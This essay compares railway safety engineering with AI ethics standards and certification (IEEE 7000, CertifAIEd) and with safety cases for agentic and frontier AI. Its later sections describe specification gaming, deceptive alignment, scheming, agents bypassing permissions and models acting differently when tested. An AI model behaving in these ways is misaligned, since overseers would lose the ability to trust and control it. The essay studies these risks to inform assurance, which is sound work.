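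The team then decides which concerns to deal with first by assessing how likely each is to arise and how severe the consequences would be. Here it might worry most that the software will reject valid claims written in poor English. A railway's risk calculation also combines likelihood with severity, but Amavasai and Hessami mention no counterpart to the tolerable hazard rate, so the team doesn't have to work out how many unfair rejections a year would be acceptable.

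The concerns become ethical value requirements, which the designers receive alongside the technical ones. One such requirement might be that two claims with the same facts must get the same decision, however well the passengers write. The designers then devise mitigations, which could include making the software extract the train, the date and the delay and decide on those alone, and having a person review every rejection. To verify the mitigations, the team could submit the same claims in good and bad English and compare the decisions.

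Throughout, the team records its concerns, analyses and mitigations. It also prepares a Case for Ethics, in which duty holders use a template to document and justify how they have met the standard's mandatory requirements. Amavasai and Hessami do not set this out beside a railway safety case, but the parts match fairly well:

| Railway safety case and the work behind it | IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|
| Definition of the system and its operating context | Context and concept of operations |
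| Hazards, from workshops and past experience | Ethical concerns, from stakeholders |
| Frequency of each hazard and the loss it causes | Likelihood and severity of each concern |
| Safety requirements, with THRs and SILs | Ethical value requirements |
| Controls in the design | Mitigations in the design |
| Hazard log | Record of concerns and mitigations |
| Verification and validation | Verification and validation |
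| Safety tasks in operation, modification and decommissioning | Outside the standard's scope |

Hessami may not be the source of the resemblance. A committee wrote the standard, and engineers in many fields start from a concept of operations and work towards validated requirements.

A safety case is used to argue that a system is acceptably safe, whereas the Case for Ethics, as Amavasai and Hessami describe it, shows that an organisation has conformed to a standard. A good process is evidence that the claims software treats people fairly, but someone still has to make the argument from the process to that conclusion.

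The last row of the table shows the largest gap. IEEE 7000 covers only the stages from concept to design, so problems that arise in deployment, use, retraining or decommissioning need separate treatment. The train operator could meet the standard in March, retrain the software on new claims in June, and start rejecting people unfairly without breaching the standard. On a railway, someone would have to analyse the risk of such a change before making it. Amavasai and Hessami say that future versions should cover monitoring after deployment. They also acknowledge that views of what is ethical vary between cultures and that designers of complex systems struggle to foresee every ethical effect, which makes later monitoring more important.

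### How a product gets a CertifAIEd mark

Hessami designed the process for CertifAIEd, so his influence is easier to trace there. The programme has five suites of criteria, which cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias, privacy and responsible governance. Each suite lists the drivers and inhibitors of the quality it covers.

Some of these factors would be familiar to a railway engineer. The accountability suite lists "random and systematic errors", poor records and rubber stamping as inhibitors. Rubber stamping here means that a person approves a machine's decisions without properly checking them. The privacy suite includes ethical decommissioning as a driver, so CertifAIEd covers a stage that IEEE 7000 leaves out. Assessors can also adapt the suites to a sector such as healthcare or finance.

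IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* sets out four steps for an applicant. In the enquiry, an authorised assessor and the applicant agree on the product, its concept of operations and the scope of the work. In ethical profiling, they draw up a risk and reward profile of the values the product affects and how much it affects people, society and the environment. This profile determines which suites apply and how many criteria the applicant has to meet. It includes rewards because Hessami pairs risks with opportunities, as in his railway work.

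In the assessment, the applicant collects evidence for each criterion, gets feedback from the assessor and submits a Case for Ethics. A separate certifier then reviews the case, writes a report and, if satisfied, issues the certificate and adds the product to a public registry.

The separate certifier is a useful check because the assessor has by then spent time helping the applicant. The profile deserves as much scrutiny as the evidence, because both sides have to agree on it and an applicant who gets a product rated as low risk has less to prove.

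Hessami also lists an ethical issues register among the programme's tools. Its name and purpose suggest a counterpart to the hazard log, although he does not describe its format.

Assessors have to be trained, and in 2024 Hessami described a three-day course for technology and design experts that led to accreditation as an assessor, and a one-day course for advisers. He also listed competence criteria and a system for managing competence. IEEE has since added a lead assessor credential and a licensing programme for people who carry out assessments. Hessami's model of competence includes experience and recent practice as well as knowledge, so by his standards the three-day course alone would not be enough.

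### The transparency suite

Nell Watson chaired the group that wrote the transparency criteria, with Hessami as technical editor. The specification that IEEE (2022) published covers the first of three levels of detail. It is not an IEEE standard, and IEEE notes that it did not go through the consensus process that a standard requires. It has six drivers and three inhibitors, each with its own requirements and evidence:

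| Factor | What the organisation must do | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: governance, capability and maturity | Have a framework for legal responsibility and ethical accountability | Chart of responsibilities, including suppliers |
| Driver: clarity and consistency of operations | Document the design and intended use, and publish a summary | Design specifications, operating scenarios |
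| Driver: awareness of interaction | Make users aware of the AI, and let them opt out or challenge its decisions | Notice before use, route to a human |
| Driver: confidence in behaviour | Make the system predictable, log deviations and correct them | Accuracy figures, logs of inputs and outcomes |
| Driver: accessible and fair control and feedback | Let users see and control how their data is used | Consent records, policy on announcing changes |
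| Driver: upholding ethical integrity | Match the system's ethical profile to the organisation's values | Ethical issues register, audits, interviews |
| Inhibitor: obfuscation of behaviour | Log effects on third parties and never cover them up | Logs, plan to reduce the effects |
| Inhibitor: concern with liability | Put transparency before worries about legal exposure | Commitment from lawyers, absence of court cases |
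| Inhibitor: protection of trade secrets | Never use trade secrets as a reason to avoid transparency | Written reasons for any compromise |

These break down into 28 requirements, of which 26 are mandatory. The other two are recommended and concern simulating and modelling the system's operation. An assessor looks for critical failings in the mandatory requirements and gives a score from 1 to 5. The usual pass mark is 3, but an assessor can ask for a higher one where the risk is high.

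Most of the evidence is documents about the organisation and its product, though some, such as accuracy figures and logs, is directly about what the system does. The absence of court cases is weak evidence, since a product may simply be too new to have led to any. Counting lawsuits also relies on the kind of after-the-fact record that Hessami distrusts in safety work.

The programme also grades products as low, medium or high impact. A low-impact product has to meet the fewest requirements, while one that could harm people's health, safety or welfare has to meet all of them. The grade is CertifAIEd's closest equivalent to a SIL because it determines how much a developer has to do, but it is based on a judgement about impact and doesn't specify a failure rate. The grade makes no difference at the published level, where all 28 requirements apply even to low-impact products.

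Each requirement also applies to all five groups of duty holders: developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and regulators. Railways divide the work more sharply, with operators setting hazard rates and suppliers meeting them. In the claims example, the software company and the train operator would both have to show that passengers can challenge a decision, and would have to agree on who handles the challenges.

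WeFA, Hessami's method of weighted factors, also uses the terms "drivers" and "inhibitors". IEEE treats the ethical qualities of a system as emergent, just as Hessami treats safety. But the specification does not mention WeFA, and its tables include no weights for the factors. It bases the overall score on how well a product meets the lower-level goals and gives no formula for combining them.

IEEE acknowledges that certification cannot cover every possibility. Technology, law and culture change, so the criteria will become outdated unless someone keeps revising them.

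### Vienna's email sorter

On 15 November 2021, IEEE (2021) announced that Vienna was the first city to earn the CertifAIEd mark. The assessment covered one piece of software at Wiener Stadtwerke, the city's public utility company. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist there who worked on the software, describes the assessment in an article for IEEE.

The company's energy supplier received more than 1,000 customer emails a day. One employee spent the whole working day skimming them and sorting them into about 15 categories so that each reached the right team. The company trained a classifier on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. After the software chooses a category, a person still reads the email, decides what to do and replies.

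Wiener Stadtwerke first explained the system to a panel of five IEEE experts. The panel considered 26 values, including dignity, trust and freedom from discrimination, and rated how likely the software was to undermine each one. Schabus does not mention a separate rating for severity. The panel put the system in the low-risk class and chose accountability as the most relevant suite, which left 43 criteria to meet.

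Some were technical, such as analysing errors and tuning the settings that control how the model learns. Others were organisational, such as preserving human authority and avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference". The company gathered software details, meeting minutes, strategy papers and definitions of people's roles into a 150-page Case for Ethics. Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022) describe this step as quite a bit of work in their slides about the project, *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*.

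This Case for Ethics was closer to a safety case than the one Amavasai and Hessami describe for IEEE 7000. It made a claim about the system itself, that the software and its use were "ethically unproblematic", and supported it with evidence for all 43 criteria. The panel commented on each criterion, suggested improvements and concluded that the case justified certification.

Schabus concludes that the framework is practical for companies and protects the people affected. The first claim is well supported, at least for a large company with a simple, low-risk system. The second is harder to accept on his word because he worked for the applicant and, according to the trade news site I-Connect007, had publicly called the programme's early results "very promising" before the pilot. He also gives no figures for misdirected emails, complaints or other harm before and after the assessment. No published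 study appears to have measured whether CertifAIEd reduces harm. An email sorter would be a poor test of this, because its worst likely mistake is to send a message to the wrong team, where a person reads it.

### Safer Agentic AI

AI agents often act without a person checking each step. In their 2026 book *Safer Agentic AI*, Watson and Hessami discuss systems that set and pursue goals, adapt to circumstances and make their own decisions. They warn that an agent's mistakes can compound before anyone notices.

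A hazard-based method depends on the delay between a hazard and the harm it causes, because that is when someone can step in. When a coat is caught in a train door, the guard has a few seconds to act, but an AI agent can make dozens of decisions in that time. Much of what Watson and Hessami recommend would either restore the delay or limit the damage an agent can do without it.

*A Blueprint for Safe Agentic AI Adoption*, an article from their publisher, Kogan Page, written in the authors' voice, names several hazards. One is specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. If the train operator told an agent to clear its backlog of compensation claims, the agent might reject them all. Another is a gap in accountability, since the fault could lie in the agent's training, its instructions or its interpretation of them. A third is a failure that spreads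 through every database and system the agent can reach. The article compares this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading sent share prices plunging within minutes.

The authors also warn of deceptive alignment, where an agent learns to appear to share its users' goals while pursuing others. They cite research by the AI company Anthropic as evidence that this is a real problem. Watson and Hessami devote one chapter to deceptive and power-seeking AI and another to conflict between agents.

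They recommend ten practices, several of which resemble the prevention and containment in Hessami's Surety framework. Before deployment, an organisation should define what the agent must do and must never do, then test whether the agent could follow an instruction literally while violating its intent. It should give the agent only the permissions it needs. The claims agent, for example, might be allowed to read claims and approve small payments, but not to reject a claim or change a passenger's bank details.

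The organisation should also start with low-risk tasks, expand only when the results are good enough, and be able to stop the agent or undo its work at each stage. Human oversight should increase as the risk rises. Where several agents work together, an observer agent could watch the group and intervene. The remaining practices include giving agents routines to check their own reasoning, looking for signs of deception, teaching users how to override the system, and working with others on standards.

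The book expands on a framework by a working group that Watson chairs and for which Hessami is process architect. The authors' website lists 34 contributors, half of them occasional. The framework has nine focus areas:

- goal alignment
- value alignment
- safe operations
- epistemic hygiene, which means keeping an agent's information accurate and its thinking clear
- transparency
- goal termination, which covers finishing tasks and retiring systems properly
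- security
- understanding of context
- responsible governance

Goal termination extends the railway idea of decommissioning to individual tasks. Unlike a train door, which stops when its job is done, an agent might keep pursuing a goal that nobody wants any more.

The framework also has nine drivers and seven inhibitors, terms it shares with WeFA and the CertifAIEd suites. In *Safer Agentic AI Foundations*, Hessami and Watson (2024) invited comments and informal peer review on an early draft.

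The article calls the recommended practices "proven" but reports no trials of them. Some, such as limiting permissions, have long been used in computer security. Monitoring for deception is less well supported because an agent, unlike a worn door lock, may behave well only when it is being watched and so pass the test.

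## Does the comparison with safety engineering hold?

Hessami makes his case across many years of papers on railways, security and AI ethics. Put together, it seems to rest on five premises:

1. Ethical qualities such as fairness belong to a whole system in its setting, as safety does.
2. A team can list a system's hazards before anyone uses it.
3. Where nobody can measure a risk, sound process and competent people can still provide assurance.
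4. The failures to guard against are unintended.
5. An independent party can withhold approval.

The list is a reconstruction, and Hessami might word it differently. Most critics of these premises write about AI assurance in general, not about him.

### Fairness as a property of the whole system

In 2011, Hessami and Karcanias sorted the emergent properties of a system's behaviour into seven groups: technical function, cost, environmental behaviour, reliability, safety and security, quality, and perceived value. The list did not include ethics, but by 2019 Hessami counted ethical value among the qualities by which people judge a system.

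An example in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* supports the addition. In it, a robot helps people with long-term conditions to dress at home, and also controls the heating, lights and curtains. If the robot opened the curtains while its user was undressed, it would violate that person's dignity, even if its arm worked well. Dignity here depends on the whole system and the room it is in, just as the safety of a train door depends on more than the door motor.

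But people agree more about injuries than about values. A broken leg is a harm in any country, while passengers could disagree about whether claims software may run extra checks on people who have made false claims before. Amavasai and Hessami grant that ethics "can be subjective".

Hessami's railway work makes the gap between safety engineering and ethics a little smaller. He warned against borrowing safety requirements from another country, and British railways had to decide how many injuries to count as equal to one death. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, calls the acceptability of risk a social matter and asks to whom a risk is acceptable. Safety engineers therefore already deal with disagreement about values, but mostly over how much harm to tolerate. In ethics, people can also disagree about what counts as harm.

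Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, try to account for that disagreement in the assurance argument. They consider the use of a system ethically acceptable if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it in that setting. In their example of an imagined city robo-taxi service, the team making the argument lists the affected groups, such as passengers, pedestrians, workers, the operator and the city council. It records the benefits and remaining risks for each group, along with any limits on people's control over their own lives. It then has to argue that these are distributed fairly.

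A forecast of total deaths would be the same whether the risk fell on passengers, who get the ride, or on pedestrians, who may get nothing from it. Railtrack kept separate lists of hazards for passengers, workers and neighbours, but Porter and colleagues also ask what each group receives in return for bearing the risk.

They know that critics call ethical principles meaningless, cut off from engineering practice and toothless. They answer that their pattern defines its terms and has a place for arguing about trade-offs. Much still depends on what counts as a "reasonable" objection, which they define as one that people would be justified in making, whether or not anyone makes it. Two teams could fill in identical tables and still disagree about whether a pedestrian's objection was reasonable. The pattern would at least show them where they disagreed, which a Case for Ethics that only documents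 conformity to IEEE 7000 might not.

Hessami and Karcanias faced a similar problem with sustainability, which they describe as an emergent property made up of simpler ones. To measure it, someone would have to identify the simpler properties, find a way to evaluate each and model how they combine, which they left for later work. The first premise therefore looks sound as a claim about where ethical qualities come from, but it doesn't give a way to measure them.

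### Listing the hazards of a general-purpose model

Railtrack used workshops to identify 284 hazards, and the same approach can work for AI with a narrow job. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* describes a satellite that detects wildfires. Its developers identified two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm, and set numerical requirements for each. The service must detect 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, locate each to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. It must not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

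A second example is software that learned to recommend drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers identified sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, as a hazard. Clinicians had made large changes in 3% of the cases studied, while the software recommended them in 35%. The researchers then penalised large changes in training and gave the software information about how much the dose was changing. On the same cases, the figure fell to 8%. That is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and a comparison with past records can't show that patients would do better. But the researchers found and reduced the hazard without waiting for the software to harm anyone.

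Hazard-based analysis is harder for large language models because they have no single job. Habli considers it "feasible though challenging" for narrow AI and significantly more complex for general-purpose models. Developers often avoid specifying a purpose, and the companies that deploy the models often lack the access they need to estimate how likely harm is. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it.

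Such models are already in use where mistakes can injure people. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) mention clinical chatbots and systems that explain the decisions of self-driving cars, and warn that the models can be too complex for established assurance methods.

Suppose a train operator builds its claims agent on one of these models. The operator knows its claims process, so it can list hazards such as rejecting a valid claim, paying the wrong person or revealing bank details. But it can't work out from that process what else the model can do, such as writing a program that gets around a restriction.

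In *The BIG Argument*, developers test the model for capabilities that would be worrying in any use, such as hiding its behaviour during tests or undermining oversight. Once somebody has chosen a use for the model, a team assesses the hazards of that use.

Hessami does not need a complete list of hazards at the start, because his hazard log stays open for as long as a product is in use. The second premise can hold in this weaker form if someone keeps watching the system and adding to the list, which IEEE 7000 does not yet require.

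### An AI agent in the train-door calculation

Hessami and Karcanias write that when a system is very complex or new, assurance comes mainly from the quality of the process and the competence of the people involved. Railways already take this approach to software mistakes, since a high safety integrity level (SIL) determines which methods a supplier should use. It is unclear how much process would have to make up for with an AI agent.

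The sum used for the train door also works for some of a claims agent's mistakes. Suppose that the operator tests the agent on 10,000 valid claims from the past, and the agent rejects 20 of them. With 500,000 valid claims a year, it would wrongly reject about 1,000. Half of those passengers appeal and get their money, and the average claim is £30. The expected loss to passengers is

1,000 × 1/2 × £30 = £15,000 a year

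If the operator decided that it could tolerate £3,000, the THR would be

£3,000 ÷ (1/2 × £30) = 200 wrongful rejections a year

The agent would have to become five times as accurate, or more passengers would have to get their money on appeal. These figures are invented, but an operator could find real ones.

It would have much more trouble with the hazard that the agent gets round its permissions and changes where payments go.

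| Term | Door opens in motion | Agent rejects a valid claim | Agent gets round its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.1 a year | About 1,000 a year, if the test claims resemble new ones | No reliable value |
| Chance that it causes a loss | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | Unknown, and depends on how soon someone notices |
| Loss each time | 0.5 lives | £30, plus unfair treatment, which has no agreed unit | Unknown, and depends on what the agent can reach |
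| Tolerable level | 0.001 deaths a year | The operator would have to choose one | None agreed |

Testing is of limited help with the last column. If the agent never bypassed its permissions in 10,000 independent trials, a standard statistical rule would let the operator be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. With 500,000 claims a year, that still allows up to 150 occurrences annually, and the calculation assumes that the agent behaves in real use as it did in the tests.

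The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic evaluations of AI agents' reliability as limited and not standardised, and notes that some problems may appear only in real use. Lee and colleagues point out that an outside company may update the model without the operator's agreement. The figure of £15,000 could then describe a version that is no longer running. They add that many AI systems have no stable set of right answers to test against, so developers argue instead that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody formally certified those either.

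An operator could make this kind of argument by comparing the agent's mistakes with those of its own staff. But Habli cautions that, for medical AI, past human performance may be a poor benchmark for situations nobody has met before, and the same caution applies here.

Process therefore has to fill several blanks in the table, and there is little firm evidence that it can. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, safety cases have been adopted by industries because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. The paper also refers to the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, after which a review warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise.

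Hessami requires a duty holder to satisfy all seven of his management principles, and he wants to measure the competence of the people who do the work, so he would not accept paperwork as proof of a good process. This would help more against carelessness than against ignorance, because a panel that scored testers of AI agents would first have to know which skills and experience make agents safer. For now, the third premise is easier to defend for the rejected claims, where the operator can check the process against results, than for the bypassed permissions.

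### Agents that work against their controls

Hessami and Karcanias distinguish safety from security by whether somebody intends the harm, and Habli makes a similar distinction. An AI agent that deceives its users to reach a goal does not fit neatly into either category, because it may bypass its controls as an attacker would, even though no person intended harm.

In 2011, Hessami and Karcanias called security a mostly human matter "currently at least", but thought it might eventually become a concern between autonomous intelligent systems, despite Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They had in mind systems that threaten one another, which is a little different from an agent that misleads its own operator.

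Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, mention work by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research that reduced a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk, the risk left after all the controls. But unlike a door lock, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so the true rate could be higher than the measured one.

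Hessami's preference for starting from a system's vulnerabilities is the best reply to the objection that safety engineering assumes failures are unintended. An operator can deny an agent access to bank details without knowing what goals it picked up in training, and Watson and Hessami recommend limits of this kind. If the operator treats the agent as a possible attacker, the comparison no longer depends on that assumption.

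The drawback is that the operator takes on the difficulties of security work, including the lack of a stable attack rate. Feakins and colleagues also note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to combine them.

### Who can refuse

Assessors have to approve a train door before it goes into service. Porter and colleagues describe similar arrangements in defence, aviation and healthcare, where assurance cases tend to inform approval before deployment.

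Regulators gained much of this power because of disasters, even though safety cases are meant to avoid the need to learn from accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* traces Britain's first safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail accident of 1988.

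CertifAIEd's certifiers have less power. They can refuse to issue the mark, but the programme is voluntary, so a developer can sell its product without the mark. Hessami and Karcanias noted in 2011 that most societies regulate safety and, increasingly, security and environmental performance, but leave duty holders and markets to decide what level of other qualities is enough.

Amavasai and Hessami appeal to companies' interests when they recommend IEEE 7000. They promise more public trust, less costly rework and fewer legal challenges, but admit that the standard takes time, expertise and money. This might persuade a careful company, but a company that expected to fail an assessment could choose not to apply for one.

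The largest AI developers have made many of these decisions themselves. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommended safeguards, company leaders could approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee provided oversight. The fifth premise therefore holds for railways but not for voluntary certification or for a company that approves its own models.

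### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Hessami wants AI developers to adopt the methods of safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues complain that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. A traditional safety case begins early in development and is maintained until decommissioning. Safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue that a finished model can be released because the developer tested it and found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers instead argue from the decisions they made throughout design, and treat a test flight without a crash as only part of the evidence.

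They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template links a claim about cyberattacks to evidence with no reasoning in between. Another proposal would give the first stage of training its own safety case, which they think would obscure how decisions at one stage affect the next.

They argue more broadly that the record of safety cases in other industries is a reason to use them for AI only if the techniques carry over as well as the name. Hessami's argument depends on the same condition, although they are not writing about him.

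Feakins and colleagues sketch an example argument about two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The results are placeholders, such as an "X%" fall in harmful outputs from filtering the training data. The sketch is a useful guide to where evidence should go, but it can't establish that a developer could get that evidence. They themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to be hard to apply to frontier AI.

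They also suggest that the capability levels in companies' safety policies could play a role similar to that of SILs. The resemblance is loose, because a SIL for a door controller sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures, while a capability level marks the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards and does not by itself specify how often those safeguards may fail.

*The BIG Argument*, from the University of York, accommodates both approaches. It appeared a year earlier and Habli worked on both papers, so it is an alternative to the companies' practice, not a rebuttal of the criticism. It calls research on dangerous capabilities "significant and essential" but treats it as one part of a larger case. For the claims agent, an argument about the underlying model would support an argument about the whole system, including its permissions and the staff who oversee it. The argument about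 the whole system would then support an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. The York team concedes that designing frontier models for safety from the start may be one of the hardest parts, given how companies develop them.

OpenAI has since moved some of this work to an earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

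In November OpenAI followed this with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for successive stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. The safeguards before release partly answer the complaint that developers start safety work too late, but they do not ensure that the safety documents will contain good arguments.

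Outsiders have also started to examine companies' arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's case that a model lacks the ability to scheme. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. METR also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company withheld from the public.
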